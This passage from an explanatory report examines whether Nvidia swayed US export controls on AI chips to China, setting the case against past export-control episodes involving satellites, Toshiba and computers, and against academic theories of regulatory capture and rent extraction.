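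The blacklist provides a second check, because the government publishes its additions. CBS News reported that Lutnick's department had gone 18 months without adding a company, the longest gap in more than a decade. That suggests a general reluctance to act rather than protection for Nvidia alone. The Wall Street Journal likewise reported, in an article Hindustan Times published as *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington’s China Hawks*, that the administration had delayed, dropped or softened many measures that might antagonise Beijing. The gap ended in late November, when the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and its subsidiaries in Thailand and Malaysia, about six months after Trump reportedly first approved action and less than two weeks after Huang's resignation put the company on front pages.

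### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială* explains that, for most of this time, Megaspeed did not need an export licence to buy advanced chips for a data centre in Singapore. BIS therefore had no application to review or conditions to set, and could only investigate after the sale. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent chips in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these rentals supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power.

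The rule BIS announced on 16 November addressed both problems by requiring licences for five more countries and limiting how much computing power data centres abroad may provide to Chinese companies. It also closed loopholes that had let Chinese companies have AI chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had all been among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. Nvidia had a commercial reason to encourage such sales, because it worried about relying on a few very large customers and wanted more business from smaller cloud companies in Asia.

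McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, called the rule good but imperfect. Its limits on renting don't apply inside the United States, so Chinese companies could move their business from Malaysia to data centres in Virginia. Closing that gap would affect the American cloud companies that own those data centres, which spend more on lobbying than Nvidia does.

The rule came out four days after Huang resigned, which suggests that Nvidia's standing mattered. But the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, because a 132-page rule is too long to have been written in four days and Trump had reportedly approved tougher measures a week before the resignation. BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with the rule, which fits reports that Lutnick's department had been the one holding out.

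The rule also means that companies will have to negotiate more deals with BIS. Sales to Singapore or Malaysia that once needed no permission now require a licence, and each licence can carry conditions on who may rent the chips. Nvidia and its customers will have the same reasons to seek looser terms as they had with the H200, and BIS will discuss those terms in private.

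## Did companies sway US export controls before AI chips?

Companies swayed US export controls several times before AI chips, mostly by lobbying openly. Between 1987 and 2000, satellite makers, computer companies and the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba pressed presidents and Congress for looser controls or lighter penalties, and largely got them. One satellite company's chairman had also given large sums to the president's party, but nobody proved that the donations had bought a decision. Investigators did conclude that satellite makers had given China rocket expertise without the required licences.

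### American satellites on Chinese rockets

American satellite makers ran short of rockets after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and China offered launches far below Western prices. In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to license exports of satellites for launch in China. These launches posed a security risk because China's Long March rockets shared components with its nuclear missiles, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999). Pentagon monitors were supposed to oversee discussions between American and Chinese engineers.

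After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress barred launches of US satellites on Chinese rockets unless the president waived the ban in the national interest. Presidents George H.W. Bush and Clinton had issued 13 waivers by 1998, according to *China*, a chronology by the Congressional Research Service.

Satellite makers also wanted the Commerce Department, which promotes exports as well as licensing them, to replace the State Department as their regulator. The State Department licensed many satellites as munitions, and the law barred it from approving munitions exports to countries under missile sanctions. In 1993 C. Michael Armstrong, who ran the satellite maker Hughes, told Clinton that sanctions on China would force him to lay off 5,000 workers. The Los Angeles Times' *China Flap Could Hurt High-Tech Exporters* credits industry officials with a key role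 in changing Clinton's mind. But the missile sanctions that Clinton imposed that August stayed in force until November 1994, when he lifted them after China promised to limit its missile exports.

In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided to keep export control of the more advanced commercial satellites in his department. The Commerce Department appealed, and in March 1996 President Clinton gave it that control. Christopher (1998), in *Satellite Exports*, insisted that "No one was overruled", because the State and Defense departments could still object to any export and take the dispute to the president. Stern (1996), in *Export Control Reform*, a now-declassified White House memo, predicted that some in Congress would accuse Clinton of "favoring business over security" but expected the Pentagon's support to weaken that criticism.

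In practice, the right to object had little effect. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that neither department ever appealed a Commerce decision on satellites, and Pentagon officials said the system discouraged appeals. The appeals system came from the 1995 executive order that also shaped today's reviews of chip licences.

### The crash and the 1998 waiver

On 15 February 1996 a Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral veered off course and crashed into a village. Insurers wanted an outside opinion on the cause. Loral chaired a committee that included Hughes engineers. The committee met Chinese rocket engineers in California and Beijing and produced more than 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral admitted that the committee had sent its report to the Chinese before consulting the State Department, but maintained that the Chinese had found the fault,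 a bad solder joint, on their own and had learned nothing sensitive.

A classified Pentagon study in May 1997 reportedly concluded that "United States national security has been harmed", but a CIA analysis at the time found no proliferation concerns. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation that September, and during it Loral asked for a waiver to launch another satellite, Chinasat-8.

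Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had given nearly $1 million to Democrats since 1995, according to CBS News' *Papers*, an Associated Press story from 1998. White House documents show how the decision went:

- On 5 February 1998 Schwartz attended a state dinner, where he meant to raise the waiver with Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, but missed him in the crowd.
- On 12 February Berger recommended approval. He warned Clinton that, according to the Justice Department's criminal division, a waiver could have "a significant adverse impact" on any prosecution.
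- On 13 February a Loral vice president wrote to Berger that the company would lose the contract without a decision "in the next day or so".
- On 18 February Clinton signed the waiver.

In Clinton and Schwartz's favour, Berger recommended the waiver before he received Loral's letter, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Was Warned Against China Launch*. The State and Defense departments also supported the waiver, and presidents of both parties had approved similar launches. But Clinton approved it knowing that he might damage a criminal case against a donor's company.

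The Justice Department's campaign finance task force reportedly found no evidence that Schwartz had corruptly influenced Clinton. Its chief, Charles LaBella, wrote in an internal memo that the matter "likely did not merit any investigation". He still urged Attorney General Janet Reno to seek an independent prosecutor because the allegations involved the president. She refused, so the people who cleared Clinton worked for his own administration. Schwartz said he had "never sought favor nor gotten favor", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Loral Chief Denies Seeking Favors Through Donations*.

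Chinese money also drew suspicion. Johnny Chung, a Democratic fund-raiser, told investigators that an executive of a Chinese state aerospace company had given him $300,000 to help re-elect Clinton. The FBI could trace only about $20,000 of it to the Democratic National Committee, and Chung spent most of the rest on himself. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that Chinese officials had put money into American campaigns, but said it had no intelligence showing that the money influenced policy or that recipients knew where it came from.

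### What the companies paid

Republican congressman Christopher Cox led a House committee of five Republicans and four Democrats that investigated technology transfers to China. In 1999 it concluded unanimously that Loral and Hughes had "deliberately acted without the legally required license" after the 1996 crash. It said their advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could help with future missiles. Both companies denied breaking the law. The committee apparently did not concentrate on political donations, so its findings do little to explain why Clinton granted the waiver.

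The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that China had used American technology in the missiles it had already deployed, and thought help from other countries had probably mattered more.

The companies settled civil charges with the State Department. Part of each settlement total was money the company spent on its own compliance.

| Company | Conduct at issue | Settled | Total | Paid to the government | Spent on compliance |
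|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Assessing a Chinese satellite motor in 1994 | June 2000 | $13 million | $8 million | $5 million |
| Loral | Review of the 1996 crash | January 2002 | $20 million | $14 million | $6 million |
| Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business | Reviews of crashes in 1995 and 1996, and other projects | March 2003 | $32 million | $20 million | $12 million |

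Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges. Hughes and Boeing acknowledged "the nature and seriousness of the offenses" and expressed regret for not obtaining licences. By January 2002 the Justice Department had ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes.

### Did Congress overcorrect?

In October 1998, months before the Cox committee published its findings, Congress used the annual defence bill to return all commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list. Clinton signed the bill but said he "strongly opposed" the transfer, which took effect on 15 March 1999. The law also required a licence for any investigation of a failed launch and a detailed justification for every new waiver for China.

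The industry soon complained that the law was driving customers to Europe. In 2001 the Satellite Industry Association said California's satellite makers had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue. It reported that the American share of orders for large communications satellites had fallen from 76% in 1997 (19 orders) to 45% in 2000 (13 orders).

Those figures imply that orders worldwide rose from about 25 to 29 and foreign makers' orders from about 6 to 16. So the worldwide slump after 2000, which others blamed for the industry's troubles, cannot explain the earlier loss. But 1997 was a peak year for American companies, and they might have lost some of their lead anyway. Congress's auditors also found in 2001 that the two departments took similar amounts of time to process licences. That weakens the complaint about delay, although foreign customers might also have worried that Washington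 would refuse a licence.

The law was broader than the problem it addressed. Loral and Hughes had given Chinese engineers advice without a licence, and a rule on crash investigations would have dealt with that directly. Congress instead put every American commercial satellite on the munitions list, including those for friendly countries. It did exempt launches by NATO members and other major allies from some of the new safeguards. In 2001 a House committee backed a bill to return control of satellites to the Commerce Department, except those that China would launch, but another committee removed that provision. Congress later allowed only a partial return.

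### Toshiba's campaign against sanctions

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight machines for milming submarine propellers, in breach of export rules that Western allies had agreed on. American officials believed the machines helped Soviet submarines run almost silently. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls after telling its government that they were for less sophisticated machinery, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*.

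In June 1987 the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to punish the parent company, Toshiba. The Senate's version of a trade bill would have banned most imports from Toshiba's entire manufacturing group for two to five years.

Toshiba paid lobbyists millions of dollars to soften the sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*. Senator Jake Garn, who led the push for sanctions, said he had never seen a campaign "so orchestrated at so many levels". Japanese officials, Toshiba executives and members of the Reagan administration approached him, and then American distributors warned him that 100,000 jobs would be lost. Two of the lobbying firms did not register as foreign agents, because the law treated their client, Toshiba America, as an American company.

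Toshiba's American customers were its best advocates. Andrew Manatos lobbied 20 or 30 members of Congress for Audiovox, which imported $10 million of Toshiba's mobile phones a month. Manatos's wife had given $1,000 to Senator Paul Sarbanes, who played a key role in negotiating the bill. Manatos called the gift irrelevant in the Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*, and it was minor compared with his commercial argument.

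The administration also opposed the Senate's ban, and in spring 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz and two other senior officials threatened a presidential veto (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Congress dropped the broad ban but kept milder sanctions in the trade bill, and Japan protested even those. By then a Japanese court had fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and given two executives suspended sentences, and the Japanese government had barred the company from exporting to the Eastern bloc for a year.

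Toshiba's lobbying helped the company, but it may also have improved the law. The Senate's ban would have hurt American importers and workers who had no part in the sale of the submarine machines. Japan and Norway also tightened their export laws, which did more to prevent another sale than a ban on Toshiba's phones would have.

### Computers and encryption

In 1992 the United States sold $30 billion of computers abroad, and more than a third of those sales needed a licence. Washington Monthly recounts that Clinton promised Silicon Valley during his campaign to ease the licensing burden. Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), much as they now use processing performance for AI chips. In September 1993 Clinton raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS.

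*Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* reports that business got "much of what it wanted" after weeks of organised lobbying. Kenneth Brody, the official who ran the panel's daily work, said "Everyone was in there," naming the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers.

Clinton loosened the limits again in 1995, and licence applications for powerful computers fell from 459 that fiscal year to 125 in 1997. The GAO's *Export Controls*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that the change had shifted some of the screening of end users from the government to manufacturers. The government still had to check machines after delivery, but the auditors thought these checks had reduced value.

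The Cox committee alleged in May 1999 that China had used the looser rules to advance its nuclear weapons programme. Just over a month later, the administration loosened them further after months of lobbying by the computer industry, according to the Arms Control Association. The industry had a strong technical argument, because without a change the government would soon have been licensing exports of ordinary office computers. An ordinary desktop already reached about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel expected to release chips above 5,000 the following year.

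In 2000 the administration raised the limit for most countries to 12,300 MTOPS. The CCIA (2000), a computer trade association, applauded the change and said it had urged the government to act. That December, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system for controlling powerful computers "ineffective".

Encryption software also moved from munitions to commercial goods. In March 1996, White House memos on satellites still described keeping encryption on the munitions list as a priority for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Later that year, President Clinton ordered the transfer of all but military encryption to the Commerce Department (Clinton 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The order required new safeguards first, so companies got a regulator they preferred but still could not export freely.

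### Was an exchange ever proved?

None of these episodes produced proof that a company had exchanged money for an export decision. The satellite affair received by far the closest scrutiny. Investigators could prove an unlicensed export from faxes, meeting records and the lack of a licence. They would have needed evidence that Clinton granted the waiver because of Schwartz's money to prove a corrupt exchange, and a donation followed by a favourable decision was not enough.

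Even so, they had better records than the public now has for the H20 and H200 decisions. Clinton had to notify Congress of each waiver, and in May 1998, within weeks of the first press reports, the White House handed over about 400 pages of internal papers. Those papers revealed the Justice Department's warning and the dates that helped Berger's defence. The Nvidia licence files released in November 2026 do not cover the advice Trump received, and Jensen Huang says he routinely deleted his messages.

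Congress acted on satellites even though no bribe had been proved, and its action hurt companies that had done nothing wrong as well as Loral and Hughes. But the computer industry won looser export limits even after the Cox committee's accusations, because its products were spreading too fast for the old limits to make sense.

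## What is regulatory capture, and what evidence would show it here?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, consistently shifts regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. Nvidia tried hard to loosen the export rules on its chips and sometimes succeeded, but that alone does not show capture. Officials may have agreed with Nvidia, obeyed a president who did, or used the rules to get money out of the company.

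### How an industry could control its regulator

The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He thought that industries try to use the government's power to force people to do things, which companies lack. They may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on rival products or government-backed prices.

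These favours cost the public more than the industry gains. Industries get them anyway because each consumer loses too little to organise against them, while a few producers stand to gain a lot. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, traces this explanation to the economist Mancur Olson. The explanation fits AI chips well, since two companies want the licences and everyone bears the security risk.

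One of Stigler's examples had a national security justification, as chip controls do. The United States used to limit oil imports, officially to ensure it had enough domestic oil in a war. Stigler put the cost to Americans at $5 billion a year or more. A tariff would also have kept out foreign oil, and the Treasury would have collected the profit. Instead the government gave import quotas to refiners, who kept the profit, so Stigler concluded that defence was not the real purpose. By the same reasoning, the 25% charge on H200 sales makes those licences look less like a gift to Nvidia than free licences would.

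Another reason Stigler's theory fits chip controls less well is that the government imposed them over Nvidia's objections. The company has mostly wanted less regulation. Stigler accepted that some regulations harm the industries they cover, but considered them exceptions.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, revised the theory in a 1976 article by assuming that officials want support from several groups at once, so no industry gets everything it asks for. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he still thinks that Stigler was broadly right, but also that useful rules can favour some companies over others. Drug safety tests, for instance, cost small innovators proportionately more than established firms. Export licensing could have a similar effect, because Nvidia's legal staff can handle customer checks and laboratory tests that a start-up could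 not afford.

### Capture without payment

An industry can also influence officials by shaping how they think. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Officials who deal with an industry every day begin to see problems its way, perhaps without noticing. The idea dates back to at least 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president in a letter against trying to abolish the new railway regulator, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars have often cited the letter as proof of capture, although Olney was only making a prediction.

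A former Commerce Department official described something like cultural capture at BIS. The official told CBS News that Tim Teter's frequent calls to Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler had changed thinking inside the department, until Nvidia's success mattered more than national security. The official spoke anonymously, and the department did not respond to CBS News. Dependence on the industry's expertise could also lead to cultural capture, especially after BIS lost senior specialists in 2025.

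Officials may also give way under pressure without changing their minds. A former official told CBS News that during the Biden administration Teter had called a senior staff member "un-American" for asking about the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips. Nvidia describes Teter's manner as respectful. Even if the account is accurate, the pressure did not work at the time, since the Biden administration later tightened the controls.

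### Rent extraction

In rent extraction, officials threaten an industry with a costly rule, and companies pay them to drop it. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* that groups organise to avoid losses as well as to obtain gains.

Suppose Congress considers a tax of $1 on every six-pack of beer. Brewers would sell less beer and earn less on each sale, so they would be willing to pay politicians up to the amount they expected to lose to stop the tax. The tax would go to the Treasury, but the payments would go to the politicians' campaigns. *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined* (McChesney, 2002) compares this to extortion. Both the company and the politician gain when the company buys a favour, as they would from a contract, but only the politician gains when the company pays to escape a threat.

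In 1982 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule requiring used-car dealers to give buyers information about warranties and defects. Dealers spent millions of dollars lobbying Congress, which vetoed the rule later that year. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, presents this as rent extraction, because the dealers paid only to keep things as they were. But the rule might have helped car buyers, and someone who thought so could describe the same events as an industry paying to block a good regulation.

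### Following the president's orders

A company has not captured BIS just because the bureau obeys a president who sides with it. The export control law gives the president wide discretion, and Trump announced the H200 decision himself. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected leaders is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency alone, because voters have some say in it.

This defence works best for decisions that voters can see. Trump told the public that he had allowed H200 sales, and those who disagreed could vote against his party. Voters could not judge the screening thresholds that Nvidia negotiated with BIS in the same way, because these became known only through leaks and testimony. The defence also fails if, as Axios reported, the Commerce Department held back Trump-approved action on diversion, because officials would have been disobeying the president in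 a way that benefited Nvidia.

Presidential direction also doesn't explain why the president decided as he did. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers laws as well as agency decisions, so an industry can in principle capture the politicians who instruct an agency. If Huang persuaded Trump with an argument about Huawei, that was ordinary lobbying, but if Trump decided because of the ballroom gift, BIS could have carried out a corrupt decision simply by following its instructions.

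### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To show that it has happened, a critic has to:

1. Say what the public interest requires, precisely enough that evidence could prove the statement wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
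3. Show that the industry acted to bring about the change, and intended it.
4. Show that these efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss set this standard because earlier scholars had often inferred capture from who benefited. Stigler, for example, found that states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where trucking competed less with the railways, and inferred that the railways had influenced the limits. But as the economist Roger Noll objected, almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a scholar who looks for winners will almost always find them. Carpenter and Moss compare the problem to a murder in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son, which is a reason to suspect the son but not enough to convict him.

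Under weak capture, a regulation still does more good than harm, but less good than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Nvidia's critics mostly allege weak, corrosive capture. They want stricter chip controls, so they don't think the whole system is worthless.

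Critics say the test is too hard to meet. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss concede that even their best example, the now-abolished board that regulated American airlines, may not satisfy every part. According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor Sidney Shapiro prefers a lower bar, under which an agency that frequently adopts rules favouring the companies it regulates "raises at least an inference of capture".

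Shapiro's approach is useful for deciding what to investigate, and Carpenter and Moss's for deciding what has been proved. Carpenter and Moss admit that their stricter test can miss capture that leaves no records. That is a danger with chip exports, because few of the records are public.

### What studies of donations and lobbying have found

Researchers have measured parts of the process in other areas of government. The most convincing evidence on access comes from an experiment in Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, a liberal campaign group emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, asking them to meet supporters of the group about a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them "local campaign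 donors", and the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

| Meeting with | Described as donors | Described as constituents |
|---|---|---|
| The member or the chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior staff member or the member | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone from the office | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they were much more likely to meet someone important. Because the researchers chose the offices at random, shared political views cannot explain the gap. The percentages are based on small numbers (about eight offices against three in the top row), but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment did not show whether access changes policy. Only nine members went on to sponsor the bill, in equal proportions from the two groups.

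Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no advantage for donors in a different experiment on how American municipalities answered public records requests. The difference between the two results makes sense, because officials must provide records to anyone, while meetings with members of Congress are scarce and optional. Export decisions involve both kinds of contact, since any company can apply for a licence but few people can phone the president.

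Two studies examined the tariffs that Trump imposed on Chinese goods in his first term. Importers could ask the US Trade Representative, the president's trade office, to exempt particular products. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,015 requests, of which the office approved 14.6%. It compared the office's decisions with companies' political spending in the 2016 election, at least two years before the tariffs began.

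Companies that had given more to Republicans were more likely to get an exemption, and those that had given more to Democrats were less likely. Increasing donations to Republicans by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies differ, raised the chance by 3.9 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. Lobbying added 2.2 points, but this effect was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for differences between states.

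Fotak and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of quid pro quo, an exchange of something of value for an official act. Lobbyists may give officials useful information, but that would not explain why donating to Democrats hurt a company's chances. The researchers also found limits to the favouritism, since requests that met the official criteria did better and companies that had given to Trump's inauguration had no advantage. Nvidia's ballroom gift resembles the inauguration donations in that both funded a presidential event or project outside a campaign, but one null result from 2018 to 2020 cannot settle whether the gift helped Nvidia in 2025.

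Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, studied a much larger set of 52,746 requests under the same tariffs. Companies that had lobbied on these tariffs were 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to get an exemption, compared with an overall approval rate of 12.9%. Lobbying helped large companies a great deal but did little or nothing for the smallest. Companies that owned subsidiaries in China did badly whether they lobbied or not.

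Eldes and colleagues doubt that quid pro quo explains most of this, because most of the companies lobbied Congress, which did not decide the requests. They think lobbying showed officials which companies the tariffs would really hurt, and that officials then put large employers first. They may be right about lobbying, and Fotak and colleagues may be right about donations. The point about size is probably the most relevant to Nvidia. Officials may give a very large company special attention because its losses would affect jobs and the stock market, even if it offers them nothing.

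### What these findings say about BIS

BIS ran a similar programme itself, for exemptions from the 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 of the exemption requests and found no connection between political spending and approval. They had expected this, because the Commerce Department posted the requests for public comment and an inspector general oversaw the process. But the department approved almost 89% of them, so any favouritism would have been harder to detect.

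In *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), the department's Office of Inspector General reported that BIS had changed an internal criterion within days of hearing from a party that objected to exemptions. Nobody appears to have told the other companies about the change, which would probably cause BIS to reject more requests. None of the more than 100 meetings and phone calls the office examined between officials and interested parties had an official record of what they discussed. A later audit by the office, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent*, found that BIS had denied requests based on incomplete and contradictory information.

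The inspector general alleged only an appearance of improper influence. Still, the episode shows how little a study of donations can reveal about BIS. A company changed a criterion by contacting the bureau, but a statistical comparison of political spending found nothing unusual. The allegations about AI chips also concern private contact far more than campaign money.

Researchers do not seem to have done a comparable study of export licences, and one would be hard to do because applications are confidential. A law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on some of them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), which could help if lawmakers share the data. Approval rates can also mislead, because most companies do not apply if they expect a refusal, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) noted about licences for blacklisted Chinese firms. Nvidia and AMD also dominate the applications for AI chips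 to China, and a study cannot estimate the average effect of lobbying from two companies that both lobbied and both got licences.

Surveys suggest that exporters as a whole have not captured BIS. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey of American companies that do business in China, 30% said that BIS largely or moderately follows its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other agencies that handle export controls. The council also cites BIS's annual reports to Congress, in which the average licence processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the think tank CSIS with 31 substantive responses, 56% of companies reported average waits of more than 180 days.

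The companies have a reason to complain, and those with the longest delays may be the most likely to answer a survey. But BIS's own figures also show that it has slowed. If industry pressure had simply weakened the bureau's resistance, exporters should be getting faster answers. The surveys are compatible with special treatment for Nvidia, whose H200 licences Kessler reportedly told staff to speed up, but also with an understaffed bureau working on whatever the president cares about most.

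### Applying the test to AI chips

The test works better on particular decisions than on the whole of chip policy, because the evidence differs so much between them.

| Decision | Did policy move away from the public interest? | What Nvidia did | Evidence that Nvidia caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales allowed again, July 2025 | Probably, judged by the government's reasons for restricting them in April | Huang asked Trump in person | Trump publicly described granting Huang's request |
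| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | Disputed; some senior officials wanted tighter limits | Huang spoke to Trump | Anonymous officials say Huang changed Trump's mind |
| Conditions on H200 licences, early 2026 | Yes, if BIS accepted weaker customer checks | Teter argued for looser terms and passed on Chinese buyers' edits | Unknown, because the drafts and licences are not public |
| Delays in acting on suspected diversion, 2025–26 | Yes, if the suspicions were sound | Teter contacted Kessler and investigators | Anonymous accounts, which Lutnick denies |

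Most of the disagreement is over what the public interest requires. One testable standard is that the United States should block exports of a chip if China cannot get equivalent computing power elsewhere. By that standard, the H20 should have stayed restricted in July 2025, because Chinese companies could not yet produce comparable chips at Nvidia's scale. Someone who cares more about a trade truce, or about keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology, could reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

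"Consistently or repeatedly" is also hard to establish. Nvidia won on the H20 and the H200, and benefited when the administration dropped the diffusion rule. It lost when the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, refused to allow Blackwell sales to China and regulated remote access in November 2026. Peltzman's theory predicts this mixed record, since a president has to satisfy people besides Huang. Weak capture does not require Nvidia to win every time, but anyone alleging it has to count the losses as well as the wins.

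Nvidia's actions are easy to prove, since Huang and Teter described much of what the company did under oath. Its intent is harder to prove, because Carpenter and Moss say capture requires a company to "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest, and Huang says he believes that selling to China is good for the United States. Applied strictly, this requirement would excuse any executive who sincerely thinks that what helps the company helps the country. A better test is whether Nvidia misled officials about the risks. The best evidence that it did is the former congressional staffers' account that Nvidia told them chip tracking was impossible while the company was developing tracking software.

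The causal evidence is strongest for the H20 because of Trump's own statement. BIS defends the licence conditions by saying that other departments approve the final terms. But GAO's *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, had recommended changes to how BIS works with those departments. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*, one recommendation was to consult the departments before changing licence conditions, which suggests that BIS had not always done so.

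### Capture or rent extraction?

The case for capture rests on former officials who say that Nvidia's wishes displaced security concerns, and on critics in both parties. Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks have reason to attack Trump, but Republicans Jim Banks and Brian Mast, who also want stricter controls, have less to gain from embarrassing him.

The evidence for rent extraction is that the government asked for the money. Trump demanded the revenue share, and the White House asked for the ballroom donation. Fotak and colleagues warn that a government can create roadblocks for companies and then remove them for its supporters.

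Whether this was extraction depends on whether Nvidia should have been free to sell the H200. If so, the 25% charge was a payment to escape an unjustified rule, like the brewers' payments. If the ban was sound, Nvidia bought permission to do something that endangers the public, and it would still profit from each chip after paying the government. That is closer to McChesney's contract, from which both sides gain, than to extortion.

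In McChesney's theory, politicians gain because payments go to them and not to the Treasury. The revenue share goes to the Treasury, so it is closer to the beer tax than to the payments brewers make to avoid it. The ballroom gift fits the theory better because it paid for a project that Trump wanted and Congress had not funded. The threat of chip tariffs also fits, since companies could seek relief by promising investments that Trump could then announce.

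The administration rejects both descriptions. It says that Trump is guided only by the interests of the American people, that its talks with Nvidia were normal practice, and that Commerce Department leaders did not interfere with investigations. Trump's refusal to license sales of Blackwell chips somewhat supports the administration, because a president who only wanted more money, or only did what Nvidia asked, would probably have allowed them.

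The administration could support its denials by releasing any security assessment that officials made before they allowed H20 sales again. Even a summary would let outsiders judge the decision on its merits. If officials made no assessment, Huang's meeting with Trump becomes a much more important part of the explanation.

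## What else could explain the decisions?

Officials may have loosened the chip rules to hold back Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, or to win a tariff truce and supplies of rare earths. They may also have wanted the revenue or disliked the rules they inherited. Each of these motives fits some decisions better than Nvidia's influence does, but none fits them all. The December 2025 approval of H200 sales to China is the hardest to explain by these motives, because the reported reason for it was a claim that Jensen Huang had already made publicly.

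### Selling older chips to hold back Huawei

In mid-July 2025, just after the government agreed to license the H20 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". A few weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters he did not want Huawei to build "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Fortune (2025) quotes both men.

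The "stack" is the chip and the software programmers use to run it. Most AI developers have built their models around CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A Chinese engineer who moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt that work, so each year of Nvidia sales makes the move harder. Those sales also leave Huawei with less money for research and fewer users to find faults in its software. If the chips on sale are a generation old, American companies keep their lead while China stays dependent on them.

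Competition from Huawei was a second argument for selling the H200. *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Trump concluded the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei. This account comes from one anonymous person familiar with the deliberations, who may have wanted them to look orderly. But Lutnick said publicly on 24 November 2025, nine days before Huang's White House meeting, that Trump was considering H200 sales (S&P Global, 2025), so the idea did not begin at that meeting.

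The comparison with Huawei may well have been fair for whole systems. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, and it expects to connect up to 100,000 in one cluster, according to Inc. Russia. However, comparable systems are little help to China if Huawei cannot make enough of them.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

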